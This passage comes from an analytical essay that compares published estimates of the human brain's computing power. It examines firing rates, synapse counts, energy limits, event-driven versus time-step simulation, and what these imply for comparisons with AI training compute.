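| AI Impacts, 2015 | 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 | 0.1 to 2 | About 500 | 9e15 to 3.4e17 | 1e13 to 2e14 |
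| Tegmark, 2017 | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e14 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e13 to 1e14 |

The estimates count different kinds of operations. Merkle counts synapse operations, Kurzweil counts calculations, and Bostrom assigns five bits to each signal and treats the bits as operations. Bostrom's inputs multiply to 2.5e17, which he rounds down to 1e17. Mead's inputs of 1e16 synapses at 10 Hz would give 1e17, but his result is 1e16. Carlsmith suspects an error, and the numbers would agree if Mead had meant 1e15 synapses.

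The seven estimates that give a single figure range from Tegmark's 1e15 operations per second to Bostrom's 1e17, a factor of 100. If they all used the same number of synapses and the same arithmetic per event, so that only the firing rate differed, the spread would be a factor of 200. Kurzweil combined the highest rate with the fewest synapses, and Tegmark combined the lowest rate with ten times as many synapses. Their published results therefore differ by a factor of only 20, although their rates differ by a factor of 200. If only the synapse count differed, the spread would be a factor of 10, or 100 with Mead's printed figure.

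Estimates that assume the same firing rate can still differ widely. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas also assumed 10 Hz, in 1996, but estimated about 1e12 operations per second, ten thousand times less than Merkle. Freitas started from only 1e13 synapses and then divided by 64, because he treated each spike as one bit and each computer operation as handling 64 bits.

### Where the high rates came from

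Kurzweil's 200 Hz looks like a maximum rate. In a 2005 book he derived a similar number of synaptic events from a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 events a second. He called the 1999 estimate conservatively high, and Bostrom also regarded his own figure as a maximum. An overestimate does little harm to someone who wants to know how much hardware would certainly be enough, but later readers who take it as a best guess will overestimate the brain's computing power.

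Rates of this size also appear on websites and in articles without any derivation. AI Impacts collected informal claims from these sources, including "5 – 50 times every second", around 10, around 100, and anything from below 1 to 200 times per second. None included references, and AI Impacts gave them little weight.

Merkle's article also contained evidence against 10 Hz. He calculated that a nerve impulse uses at least 5e-15 joules for each millimetre it travels along an insulated axon. On 10 watts, the brain's impulses could therefore cover at most 2e15 millimetres per second. He guessed from the time people take to recognise an image that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre, which gives at most 2e15 synaptic events per second. Spread over his 1e15 synapses, that is 2 Hz, a fifth of the rate he had assumed. Merkle considered the two results close, which is reasonable for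 estimates this rough, and his guess about spacing is weak. But the comparison already suggested that the brain's energy supply would not support 10 Hz at that many synapses.

### How AI Impacts reached 0.1 to 2 Hz

The stronger of AI Impacts' two arguments starts from Lennie's energy-based estimate of 0.16 Hz for the cortex. The other takes recordings from the visual cortex of cats and macaques, which averaged 3 to 18 Hz, and divides them by ten on the grounds that about 90 percent of neurons are silent. The result, 0.3 to 1.8 Hz, seems to confirm the energy-based estimate.

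The division by ten is hard to defend. It uses the 90 percent figure from the counting argument, which Levenstein and Okun rejected in 2022, after AI Impacts last updated its page. Using pipette recordings, O'Connor and colleagues found that only 13 percent of neurons were silent in the barrel cortex of mice. A correction of that size would leave the visual cortex averages at about 2.6 to 16 Hz. Recording only visually responsive cells also raised those averages by an unknown amount, so without the division by ten they don't independently support a rate near 1 Hz in people, and only the energy evidence remains.

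AI Impacts then used the rate to estimate the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a computer benchmark that measures how many links a machine can follow each second as it searches a network. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* treats neurons as the network's nodes and each spike that passes between them as one link followed, so the brain's TEPS is its number of synaptic events per second. Multiplying 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 Hz gives 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS, the range in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*.

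At one FLOP per event, the brain would therefore need at most 6.4e14 FLOP/s. But AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the same count to between 9e15 and 3.4e17 FLOP/s, which is higher than most of the estimates that assumed 10 Hz. It uses about 500 FLOPs per event, which more than cancels the effect of a low firing rate. That figure comes from eight supercomputers, which could typically perform about 500 FLOPs in the time they took to follow one link. The ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in such machines. It doesn't measure how much arithmetic a synapse needs, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

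### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith thought AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 Hz was reasonable. He gave most weight to the energy estimates and narrowed the range to 0.1 to 1 Hz, partly because he was working to the nearest order of magnitude and partly because Lennie had treated 0.94 Hz as an overestimate.

These rates give 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second, the basis of Carlsmith's estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range and AI Impacts' range add little support to each other because both depend mainly on Lennie's calculation. The corrections to that calculation mostly give 0.2 to 1.7 Hz, which would roughly double both ends of Carlsmith's range.

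An average firing rate below 0.1 Hz would not surprise Carlsmith much. Partly for that reason, and partly because a single FLOP might cover several spikes, he gives about a 15 percent chance that fewer than 1e13 FLOP/s would be enough for a model with one unit per neuron and one connection per synapse. He puts about 30 percent on 1e13 to 1e15, another 30 percent on 1e15 to 1e17, and the remaining 25 percent on higher figures, mostly because neurons and synapses may be complex. His median is around 1e15.

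The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use higher rates, between 1 and 10 Hz. Anthony Zador, who co-authored the recordings from the auditory cortex of awake rats, used 1 Hz, while the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested roughly 10 Hz. Replacing Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 Hz with 1 to 10 Hz raises both ranges tenfold, to between 1e14 and 1e16 events per second and between 1e14 and 1e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers 10 Hz possible but notes that Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by one to two orders of magnitude.

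An average rate of 10 Hz is very unlikely for the cortex, because it exceeds 6.7 Hz, the highest limit based on Lennie's estimate of the energy supply. The lower end of the experts' range, 1 Hz, fits the corrected energy estimates well. The experts may have been thinking of rodents, since awake rats and mice average several hertz in the areas that researchers record from most.

### High rates and high synapse counts compete for energy

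Carlsmith's upper limit of 1e15 events per second requires 1e15 synapses that each receive one spike per second. He suggests in a note that the energy budget might rule out some combinations of synapse count and rate. This can be roughly tested with Lennie's figures, in which a spike causes currents at 17,500 synapses. Reversing those currents takes about 1.2e9 molecules of ATP, or around 70,000 per synaptic event, so 1e15 events per second would use 7e19 molecules per second. The whole cortex produces only 5.7e19 per second, and the whole brain about 1.3e20.

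The brain would therefore use over half its energy on synaptic currents, not counting the energy needed to send spikes along axons. This makes 1e15 improbable but not impossible, since weaker or less reliable synapses would use less energy per event.

The same energy constraint makes the product of synapse number and firing rate more certain than either factor. Lennie assumed about twice as many cortical synapses as Tang and colleagues estimated. If a neuron has half as many synapses, each spike uses less energy, so the neuron can fire more often on the same energy budget. Reworking Lennie's calculation with Tang's 1.64e14 synapses raises the rate from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz. The cortex then has 3.6e13 events per second, compared with 5.2e13 on Lennie's own figures, so halving the number of synapses reduces the number of events by only about 30 percent.

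Estimators lose this advantage when they take the firing rate from one source and the synapse count from another. Multiplying Lennie's 0.16 Hz by Tang's synapse count gives 2.6e13 operations per second, which is lower than either estimate that takes both numbers from the same source.

### The rate's share of the uncertainty

The firing rate's contribution to the total uncertainty depends on whose estimates of the rate one considers plausible. The table gives the width of each factor's range in orders of magnitude. The last row combines AI Impacts' synapse counts with the corrected energy estimates.

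| Firing rates considered | Synapses | Rate | FLOP per event | Total | Rate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 Hz (Carlsmith) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.1 to 10 Hz (Carlsmith and his experts) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.1 to 200 Hz (all published rates) | 1 | 3.3 | 2 | 6.3 | 52% |
| 0.2 to 1.7 Hz (corrected energy estimates) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2 | 3.2 | 29% |

The assumed firing rate is the largest source of uncertainty only if the average could plausibly be 100 or 200 Hz. Once the energy evidence rules out those values, the largest source is the number of operations per event.

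Adding the widths overstates the total uncertainty, because the result reaches its extremes only if all three factors are at the ends of their ranges together. Suppose the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale. Then 90 percent of combinations give between 7e13 and 1.4e16 FLOP/s, a span of 2.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4. Knowing the mean firing rate exactly would narrow the span only to 2.1 orders, while knowing the right number of FLOPs per event would narrow it to 1.4.

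If the average firing rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 Hz, the 90 percent span of the estimate would be 2.9 orders of magnitude, and measuring the rate perfectly would again reduce it to 2.1. Better recordings would therefore help more by settling whether the human average is nearer 1 Hz or 10 Hz than by narrowing it further within Carlsmith's range.

More recent work has not settled the disagreement. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the number of spikes crossing synapses near 1e15 per second. That implies an average firing rate of 1 Hz if the brain has 1e15 synapses, but 5 Hz if it has 2e14, which is closer to AI Impacts' count.

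### From the cortex to the whole brain

Most of the evidence on firing rates concerns the cortex, which has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. AI Impacts tried to extend the energy estimate to the rest. It assumed that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume times its firing rate. The neocortex has 80 percent of the volume and uses 44 percent of the energy, so

**whole-brain rate = 0.16 Hz × 0.80 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.29 Hz**

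A cortical rate of 1 Hz, which AI Impacts treats as a high estimate, becomes 1.82 Hz in the same way.

The two percentages describe different tissue. The 80 percent comes from a neocortex of about 1,006 cubic centimetres, which would weigh roughly a kilogram and includes the white matter, the bundles of insulated axons under the cortical sheet. The 44 percent comes from Lennie, who uses a cortical weight of 475 grams, about 38 percent of the brain. Replacing 80 percent with 38 percent in the formula gives a whole-brain rate of 0.14 Hz, which is slightly below the cortical rate instead of nearly twice as high.

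The assumption about energy is also doubtful, since much of a region's energy goes to maintaining resting potentials and cellular housekeeping, neither of which depends on how often its neurons fire. AI Impacts said it had little confidence in the result.

A more basic problem is that any such average uses the wrong weights. A count of synaptic events needs an average weighted by each neuron's outgoing connections, but the formula gives equal weight to each cubic centimetre of tissue, and a mean firing rate gives equal weight to each neuron. AI Impacts acknowledged that it wanted to know how often synapses convey spikes, but used neurons' firing rate as a proxy because the synaptic rate was too hard to find.

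### Adding up the cell types

The exact count is a sum over types of neuron:

**synaptic events per second = Σ (neurons × rate × output synapses per neuron)**

The usual shortcut, mean rate times total synapses, leaves out the covariance between rate and number of outputs. Writing N for the number of neurons, r for a neuron's rate and s for its number of output synapses, the relation is

**exact count = N × (mean of r × mean of s + covariance of r and s)**

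The covariance is positive if neurons with many outputs tend to fire faster, in which case the shortcut gives too low a figure. It is negative if they tend to fire more slowly.

A synapse receives spikes at the firing rate of the sending cell, so using the receiving cell's rate can greatly inflate an estimate for the cerebellum. The cerebellum has about 28 million Purkinje cells, each receiving around 174,000 synapses, nearly all from granule cells, which make up most of the brain's neurons. If granule cells fire at 0.1 Hz, these synapses receive about 5e11 spikes per second in total. Purkinje cells fire at tens of hertz even without a stimulus, and multiplying the synapses by a Purkinje rate of 50 Hz instead would give 2.4e14, about 500 times as many and more than many estimates for the entire brain.

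A simplified brain with three types of neuron shows how the assumed firing rate affects the total. It has 16 billion cortical neurons that fire at 1 Hz and have 10,000 output synapses each, 69 billion granule cells with 500 output synapses each, and 28 million Purkinje cells that fire at 50 Hz and have 1,000 output synapses each, a number chosen only for illustration. The table compares two rates for the granule cells, 0.1 Hz and the 3 Hz that Howarth and colleagues assumed.

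| | Granule cells at 0.1 Hz | Granule cells at 3 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Events from cortical neurons, per second | 1.6e14 | 1.6e14 |
| Events from granule cells | 3.5e12 | 1.0e14 |
| Events from Purkinje cells | 1.4e12 | 1.4e12 |
| **Exact total** | **1.6e14** | **2.6e14** |
| Mean rate over all neurons | 0.29 Hz | 2.6 Hz |
| Mean rate × total synapses | 5.6e13 | 5.1e14 |

In the first case the shortcut gives a third of the exact total, because cells with few outputs lower the mean rate. In the second case it gives nearly twice the exact total. The unknown granule cell rate changes the shortcut's answer by a factor of nine but the exact total by a factor of only 1.6. Even if granule cells fired at 7 Hz, about the most the cerebellum's energy use allows, the exact total would rise only to 4e14.

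Purkinje cells hardly affect the result in either case. Their high rate cannot make up for their small numbers.

For counting synaptic events, a better shortcut is to apply the cortical rate to every synapse in the brain. In this example, the result is 1.9e14, 18 percent too high in the first case and 27 percent too low in the second. AI Impacts suggested this as a reasonable approximation before it attempted the finer calculation. It works because most of the brain's synapses appear to be in the cortex, though counts for the cerebellum are poor.

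### A sum by region and firing type

In *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012) estimated how much data a hypothetical network of microscopic robots would have to handle if one robot sat at each synapse in the human brain and reported every spike. They divided the brain into regions and the neurons in each region into three types by firing pattern. They assumed average rates of 7.5 Hz for regular-spiking neurons, 30 Hz for bursting neurons, which fire in rapid clusters, and 50 Hz for fast-spiking neurons. They then multiplied the average rate in each region by its number of synapses and added up the results.

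The total was 4.31e15 synaptic events per second across 2.42e14 synapses, or about 18 Hz per synapse. The cortex contributed 3.03e15 of this. For its neurons they used shares of 54 percent regular-spiking, 43 percent bursting and 3 percent fast-spiking, so the average is

**0.54 × 7.5 + 0.43 × 30 + 0.03 × 50 ≈ 18.5 Hz**

Bursting neurons account for 70 percent of that average. Martins and colleagues cite studies that put the share of bursting neurons between 4 and 43 percent, and they used the top of the range. If they had used 4 percent and replaced the remaining bursting neurons with regular-spiking ones, the average would be 9.7 Hz. Their separate row for the frontal lobe has only 5 percent bursting neurons, and its average works out to 8.6 Hz.

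These rates are what the cells might achieve with appropriate stimulation, according to Martins and colleagues, rather than averages over ordinary activity. They also list recorded waking rates of 9.4 Hz for regular-spiking, 15.0 Hz for bursting and 23.7 Hz for fast-spiking neurons. With the same proportions of each cell type, these would lower the cortical average to 12.2 Hz. Even that may be too high, because extracellular recordings tend to overestimate the mean.

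Dividing the brain into regions also adds less than it seems to. Martins and colleagues had no data on firing types for many regions, so they used the cortical percentages there. This gives the cerebellum, almost all of whose neurons are granule cells, a rate of about 18 Hz, more than twice what the energy supply appears to allow. They also assumed that synapses are spread evenly among the three types, so within each region they are using the old shortcut of multiplying the mean rate by the total number of synapses. Multiplying the cortical rate by all the synapses in the brain gives 4.5e15, within 4 percent of the full sum.

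Martins and colleagues also had to guess the number of synapses in the human cerebellum. They found no published count, so they combined synaptic densities and counts per cell from rats with the size of the human cerebellum. They say this is probably the largest remaining source of error in their total of 4.31e15 plus or minus 0.86e15. But that margin doesn't include uncertainty in the firing rates. The margin for the cortex is 16 percent, which is exactly the uncertainty in its number of synapses.

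The rates are a far larger source of error, because Martins and colleagues assume 18.5 Hz for the cortex, nearly three times the 6.7 Hz limit. Multiplying their cortical synapse count by a rate of 0.2 to 1.7 Hz gives 3.3e13 to 2.8e14 synaptic events per second in the cortex, 11 to 92 times fewer than they estimated.

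## When the firing rate stops mattering to the count

Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate assumes that a synapse requires no computation when no spike arrives. Carlsmith calls this the sparse FLOPs assumption. If it is wrong, and a computer has to do arithmetic at every synapse all the time, the estimate no longer depends on the firing rate and rises by several orders of magnitude. Even if idle synapses require no computation, the firing rate can have little effect on the estimate, because the computer may still have to work out many times a second whether each neuron fires.

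### Events and time steps

An event-driven count charges operations only when a spike reaches a synapse. A time-step count divides time into short steps, often of one millisecond, and charges every synapse at every step:

**1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second**

The firing rate does not appear in this formula. Each update may take more than one FLOP, and steps of 0.1 milliseconds would raise the count tenfold.

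The ratio between the two counts is the number of steps per second divided by the firing rate. With one-millisecond steps, it is 5 at Kurzweil's 200 Hz, 1,000 at 1 Hz and 10,000 at 0.1 Hz. The choice of method therefore made little difference to estimates that assumed very high rates, but at realistic rates it matters more than any other choice in the estimate.

Carlsmith says that several experts use time steps by default. For example, a 2008 report on brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith thinks this figure doesn't match the report's own method, since 1e15 synapses at 10 FLOPs per step and 1,000 steps per second would require 1e19 FLOP/s.

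### Why an idle synapse might cost nothing

If each spike simply adds a synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, a synapse without a spike adds zero, so a program that skips it computes the same voltage.

Skipping can also work when a synapse's effect fades gradually. Suppose the effect x decays exponentially with a time constant τ. A program that runs on a clock shrinks x slightly at every step, but an event-driven program can store the time of the last spike and catch up when the next one arrives:

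**x now = x after the last spike × exp(−time elapsed ÷ τ)**

The receiving neuron still needs the combined effect of its synapses in the meantime. If their individual effects all fade at the same speed, one running total per neuron is enough.

The saving is large because spikes are rare. In *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) note that simulations typically use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a neuron firing at 3 Hz goes about 3,000 steps between spikes. At Lennie's 0.16 Hz, it would go more than 60,000 steps.

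The practical objection is that events are awkward for computers to handle. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation methods, finds that the computation needed for an event-driven simulation grows with F × N × p, where F is the firing rate, N the number of neurons and p the number of synapses per neuron. Estimates of the brain's computing power use the same product. But each operation takes more computation than in a clock-driven program, because the computer has to keep a queue of upcoming events in order.

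*Introducing numerical bounds to improve event-based neural network simulation* (2008) gives figures for this overhead. Its event-based program handled about 2 million updates per second, against 50 million for a minimal clock-based one, so each update took 25 times as long. If the same ratio applied to synapses, then at a firing rate of 1 Hz an event-driven program would still be 40 times faster than one with millisecond steps, and it would lose its advantage only above 40 Hz. Spreading the work over many processors adds more overhead. *OACM* (2026) explains that the processors have to keep waiting for each other so that events happen in the right order. It also describes a simulator that uses events for the quiet parts of a network and time steps for the busy parts.

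Carlsmith regards all this as an engineering problem, not a fact about what the brain's tasks require. That is reasonable for estimating the necessary arithmetic, which doesn't include queues and waiting, but less helpful for judging whether a particular machine would be fast enough. Carlsmith also limits the assumption to synapses whose weights stay constant between spikes, so learning is the main case where it could fail.

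### When neurons cost more than synapses

Many simulators combine the two methods. *Anatomy of a Cortical Simulator* (Ananthanarayanan and Modha, 2007) describes C2, an IBM program that runs neurons on a clock and synapses on events. C2 updates every neuron at each step, typically a millisecond, but processes a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

Neurons and synapses are treated differently because a neuron receives far more spikes than any one of its synapses. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues calculate that a neuron with 10,000 incoming synapses receives a spike every 0.03 milliseconds if its inputs fire at 3 Hz, so it has input to process at every time step. This argument weakens at low rates. With 1,000 synapses and inputs at 0.1 Hz, a neuron would receive only 100 spikes per second, and about nine in ten one-millisecond steps would have no input.

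The cost of the combined method has two parts:

**FLOP/s = (neurons × steps per second × FLOP per step) + (synapses × firing rate × FLOP per event)**

A lower firing rate shrinks only the part for synapses. The two parts are equal when

**firing rate = (steps per second × FLOP per step) ÷ (synapses per neuron × FLOP per event)**

With 1e11 neurons, 1e14 synapses, 1,000 steps per second and 1 FLOP per operation, this break-even rate is 1 Hz. At 0.1 Hz, deciding whether neurons fire takes 1e14 FLOP/s and synaptic events take only 1e13, even though synapses outnumber neurons 1,000 to 1.

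Realistic models of a neuron need more than 1 FLOP per step. The table uses FLOP counts that Carlsmith collected, partly from a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, and adds 1 FLOP per event for each of 1e14 synapses. The simplest model, a ReLU, is an operation from artificial neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. Izhikevich's own model uses two equations to reproduce many firing patterns, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the ion channels that produce a spike.

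| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s for all neurons | Break-even rate | Total at 0.1 Hz | Total at 1 Hz | Total at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, every 10 ms | 1e13 | 0.1 Hz | 2e13 | 1.1e14 | 1e15 |
| 1 FLOP, every 1 ms | 1e14 | 1 Hz | 1.1e14 | 2e14 | 1.1e15 |
| Izhikevich, 13 FLOPs every 1 ms | 1.3e15 | 13 Hz | 1.3e15 | 1.4e15 | 2.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 120 FLOPs every 0.1 ms | 1.2e17 | 1,200 Hz | 1.2e17 | 1.2e17 | 1.2e17 |

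With Izhikevich's model, raising the firing rate from 0.1 to 1 Hz increases the total by only 7 percent. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the rate makes almost no difference, because the break-even rate is faster than neurons can fire. The rate matters again if the estimate assumes more synapses or more computation per synaptic event. With 1e15 synapses and 100 FLOPs per event, the break-even rate for Izhikevich's model falls to 0.013 Hz, and synaptic events account for most of the total at any plausible rate.

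Computation in the dendrites could make the neurons' share even larger. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second, or one spike per millisecond in total. Suppose it also has 100 dendritic branches, and transforming each branch's combined input takes 10 FLOPs. Recomputing every branch each millisecond takes 1,000 FLOPs, compared with 1 FLOP for adding the spike. Across the brain, this recomputing takes 1e17 FLOP/s. But a branch that receives no input may not need recomputing. If the program updated only the branch where the spike arrived, each spike would take 11 FLOPs, and the total would again depend on the firing rate.

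Similar methods could avoid updating whole neurons at every time step. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over several steps and then calculating all its output spikes for those steps together. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate appears to count the computation for a firing decision only when the neuron fires. At 1,200 FLOPs per spike, 1e11 neurons firing at 0.1 to 1 Hz would need 1.2e13 to 1.2e14 FLOP/s, about as much as their synapses would need at 1 FLOP per event. Nobody has shown that such shortcuts would preserve everything the brain does, but they suggest that the figures based on fixed time steps reflect a convenience of simulation more than a requirement.

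Figures from actual simulations can be higher for other reasons. Ananthanarayanan's team estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 1e18 FLOP/s, hundreds of times the total for Izhikevich's model in the table, even though their program did no work at idle synapses. Factors other than arithmetic often limit these programs. Izhikevich, for instance, lacked the memory to store 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his simulation had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step.

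### The dispute between Byrnes and davidad

The strongest case for counting computation at idle synapses comes from learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, agree that the brain has about 1e14 synapses, but their estimates of how much arithmetic each one needs differ by a factor of 1,000.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, prefers a firing rate of 0.1 Hz over 1 Hz and considers 1 FLOP per spike enough, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s. He treats 1e14 FLOP/s, or 1 FLOP per synapse per second, as a very conservative upper bound. The corrected energy estimates of 0.2 to 1.7 Hz suggest that his rate is too low, but his upper bound covers a rate of 1 Hz.

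He also argues that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithms would not need to imitate its neurons. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator is a very slow way to multiply two numbers. Byrnes would reduce the estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for this reason, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number. Emulators of old game consoles illustrate this. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator of it needed a 3-gigahertz computer, while less exact ones played the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

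In a reply on the social network X, quoted beneath Byrnes's post, davidad estimates about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. He would give a much lower figure for using what the brain has already learned. He bases the higher figure on the chemistry that changes synapses and other parts of the cell. He guesses that each small compartment of a neuron has about ten interacting variables that change around 100 times a second, and multiplies the two to get 1,000. Carlsmith had interviewed davidad for his own report, so their estimates are not entirely independent.

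Byrnes's estimate is proportional to the number of spikes, but davidad's, as he states it, does not depend on spikes, because the variables keep changing whether or not a spike arrives. Better measurements of firing rates could therefore show that Byrnes's estimate is too low or too high, but they could not test davidad's.

That would change if the chemistry changed little between spikes. Suppose the ten variables changed for only a tenth of a second after each spike. A computer would then need about 100 FLOPs per spike and could skip the time in between. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, that would be 10 to 100 FLOPs per synapse per second, which is between the two estimates and depends on the firing rate again.

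Byrnes thinks that the vast majority of spikes have nothing to do with learning, since the cortex probably updates only where something surprising happens. Learning could still account for most of the computation. If 1 percent of spikes triggered learning and each of those took 1,000 FLOPs, learning would add an average of 10 FLOPs per spike, ten times what he allows for everything else. His estimate therefore depends on learning being rare and also taking few FLOPs each time it occurs.

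### Can a computer learn only at spikes?

Simulations show that some kinds of learning do not require constant updating of every synapse. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. The rule depends on differences of a few milliseconds, but the simulator described in *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013) applies it only when spikes occur. It strengthens a neuron's incoming synapses when the neuron fires and weakens a synapse when a spike arrives there. Updating each synapse at the spikes of both neurons roughly doubles the number of events but keeps the total proportional to the firing rate.

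Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues did the same for a more powerful learning rule called e-prop. Each synapse keeps a record of how it has recently influenced the receiving neuron, and signals about the network's errors turn this record into a change of weight. The original program updated every synapse at every step. In the new version, neurons store their recent history, and a synapse makes its missed updates when it next receives a spike. When the network was trained to produce a set pattern, errors fell in the same way in both versions. When it was trained to weigh evidence, small rounding differences eventually produced different spikes, but both versions learned the task. The new version also ran on networks of up to 2 million neurons.

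To catch up, the synapse still has to process the stored history of each training example in which it received a spike, and an example typically lasts one or two seconds. It can skip the examples in which it received none. At 0.16 Hz, about 85 percent of synapses would receive no spike during a one-second example, compared with only 5 percent at 3 Hz. If catching up on one example took 1,000 FLOPs, the average would be about 150 FLOPs per synapse per second at 0.16 Hz and 950 at 3 Hz. The computation needed for event-driven learning can therefore depend on the firing rate and still be far more than 1 FLOP per spike.

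These results undercut the argument that precise timing alone requires constant updates. They do not rule out davidad's view, because he thinks the variables interact nonlinearly, and a program often cannot jump ahead in such a system without calculating the steps in between. No one knows whether the brain needs that chemistry to learn. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to learning budgets of 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike at a synapse. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, that comes to 0.1 to 100 FLOPs per synapse per second, well below davidad's figure. Other experts were agnostic or open to much higher numbers.

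### Zeros in artificial networks

The same question about idle connections applies to artificial networks, and most current hardware handles them inefficiently. Graphics processors are fastest at dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies every number in one grid by the matching numbers in another, including zeros. Carlsmith quotes the chipmaker Cerebras, which designs hardware to skip multiplications by zero, as saying that half to nearly all of the numbers in deep learning are often zero.

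A commenter on Byrnes's post challenged his claim that one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, would probably be enough to match a human mind. The card performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s, but only on dense grids. The commenter argued that cortical neurons connect to at most a tenth of their neighbours, so a grid for 1e14 synapses would need 1e15 entries, most of them zeros for connections that do not exist. Processing the whole grid 100 times a second would take 1e17 FLOP/s. Another commenter multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 steps per second and got 6.8e16. Both estimates count operations at every time step, whether or not a neuron fires, so neither would change if neurons fired a tenth as often.

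The first commenter also pointed out that the chip has to fetch each weight from memory. At one byte per operation, 1e14 operations per second would need about 100 times the card's memory bandwidth. A lower firing rate would help if the program could fetch only the weights that spikes reach. At 0.1 Hz, it would then need about 10 times the card's bandwidth. Byrnes doubts that a program would need to store a separate weight for every synapse.

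AI developers avoid some of this waste with mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into blocks called experts. A small component called a router selects a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). The chip skips the other experts and runs dense multiplication on the selected ones. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 1 in 18. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion of about 1 trillion, or 1 in 31.

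The reduction in training compute is smaller than these ratios suggest. Experiments indicate that a model using one parameter in 8 performs as well as a dense model trained with about 3 times as much compute, and a model using one in 30 performs as well as a dense model trained with about 6 times as much. Idle parameters still help, since the router can use them for other tokens, but they help less than parameters that work on every token. These sparser models also need more training data per active parameter.

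The fairest comparison for an event-driven count of the brain is the number of operations on a model's active parameters, because both leave out connections that are not in use at the time. Counting all of a model's parameters for every token corresponds to the time-step count, which includes every synapse. Comparing an event-driven figure for the brain with Kimi K2's total parameters would make the model's computation look about 31 times larger than it is. The active count is still not strictly event-driven, because it includes multiplications by zero inside the chosen experts. If nine-tenths of the inputs there were zero, it would be up to ten times too high for a like-for-like comparison.

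The share of active parameters is harder to compare with the share of active neurons, because no fixed length of brain activity corresponds to a token. At an average rate of 0.16 Hz, about 0.016 percent of neurons fire in any given millisecond. Byrnes loosely equates one forward and backward pass through the language model GPT-3 with 0.3 seconds of human thought. In that time, nearly 5 percent of neurons would fire at least once if they all had the same average rate, which is close to the share of parameters that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. So the brain looks hundreds of times sparser than DeepSeek-V3 over a millisecond, but about equally sparse over 0.3 seconds.

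## What the uncertainty does to claims of headroom up to the brain's level

Some forecasters use estimates of the brain's compute to judge how much AI algorithms could still improve. If a person learns a job with less computation than developers use to train an AI to do it equally well, then a more efficient way of learning exists, and better algorithms could in principle match it. The ratio of the AI's training compute to the compute the person used to learn is a lower bound on algorithmic headroom, the factor by which better algorithms could still cut the compute needed for a given ability, or raise ability at fixed compute.

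The human side of the comparison is lifetime learning compute, a brain compute estimate multiplied by the number of seconds a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, which estimators round to 1e9. In orders of magnitude,

**gap = log10(training FLOP) − log10(brain FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds)**

A lower firing rate makes the brain look more efficient, so it widens the gap. If the estimate of the brain's compute is proportional to the mean firing rate, a rate ten times lower adds one order of magnitude to the gap. Rounding the learning time in seconds matters much less. Using twenty years of learning, minus eight hours a night for sleep, would add only 0.4 orders of magnitude.

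### Two published gaps with the same human figure

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) estimates that human lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP. It forecasts that training GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more, assuming training compute grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, compare a person with a hypothetical AI that can do all the research at an AI company. They suppose that training the AI takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what they expect the largest developer to be able to afford by the end of the decade. The figure for a person's lifetime learning is again 1e24 FLOP, so the gap is four orders of magnitude. They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the result to between two and six orders.

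The two gaps differ only because of the AI figures. Davidson and Houlden multiply 1e15 FLOP/s, which they take from Carlsmith's report, by 1e9 seconds to get a human total of 1e24 FLOP. Forethought's total is the same, which implies the same 1e15 FLOP/s. Their agreement on the human figure therefore adds no evidence about the brain.

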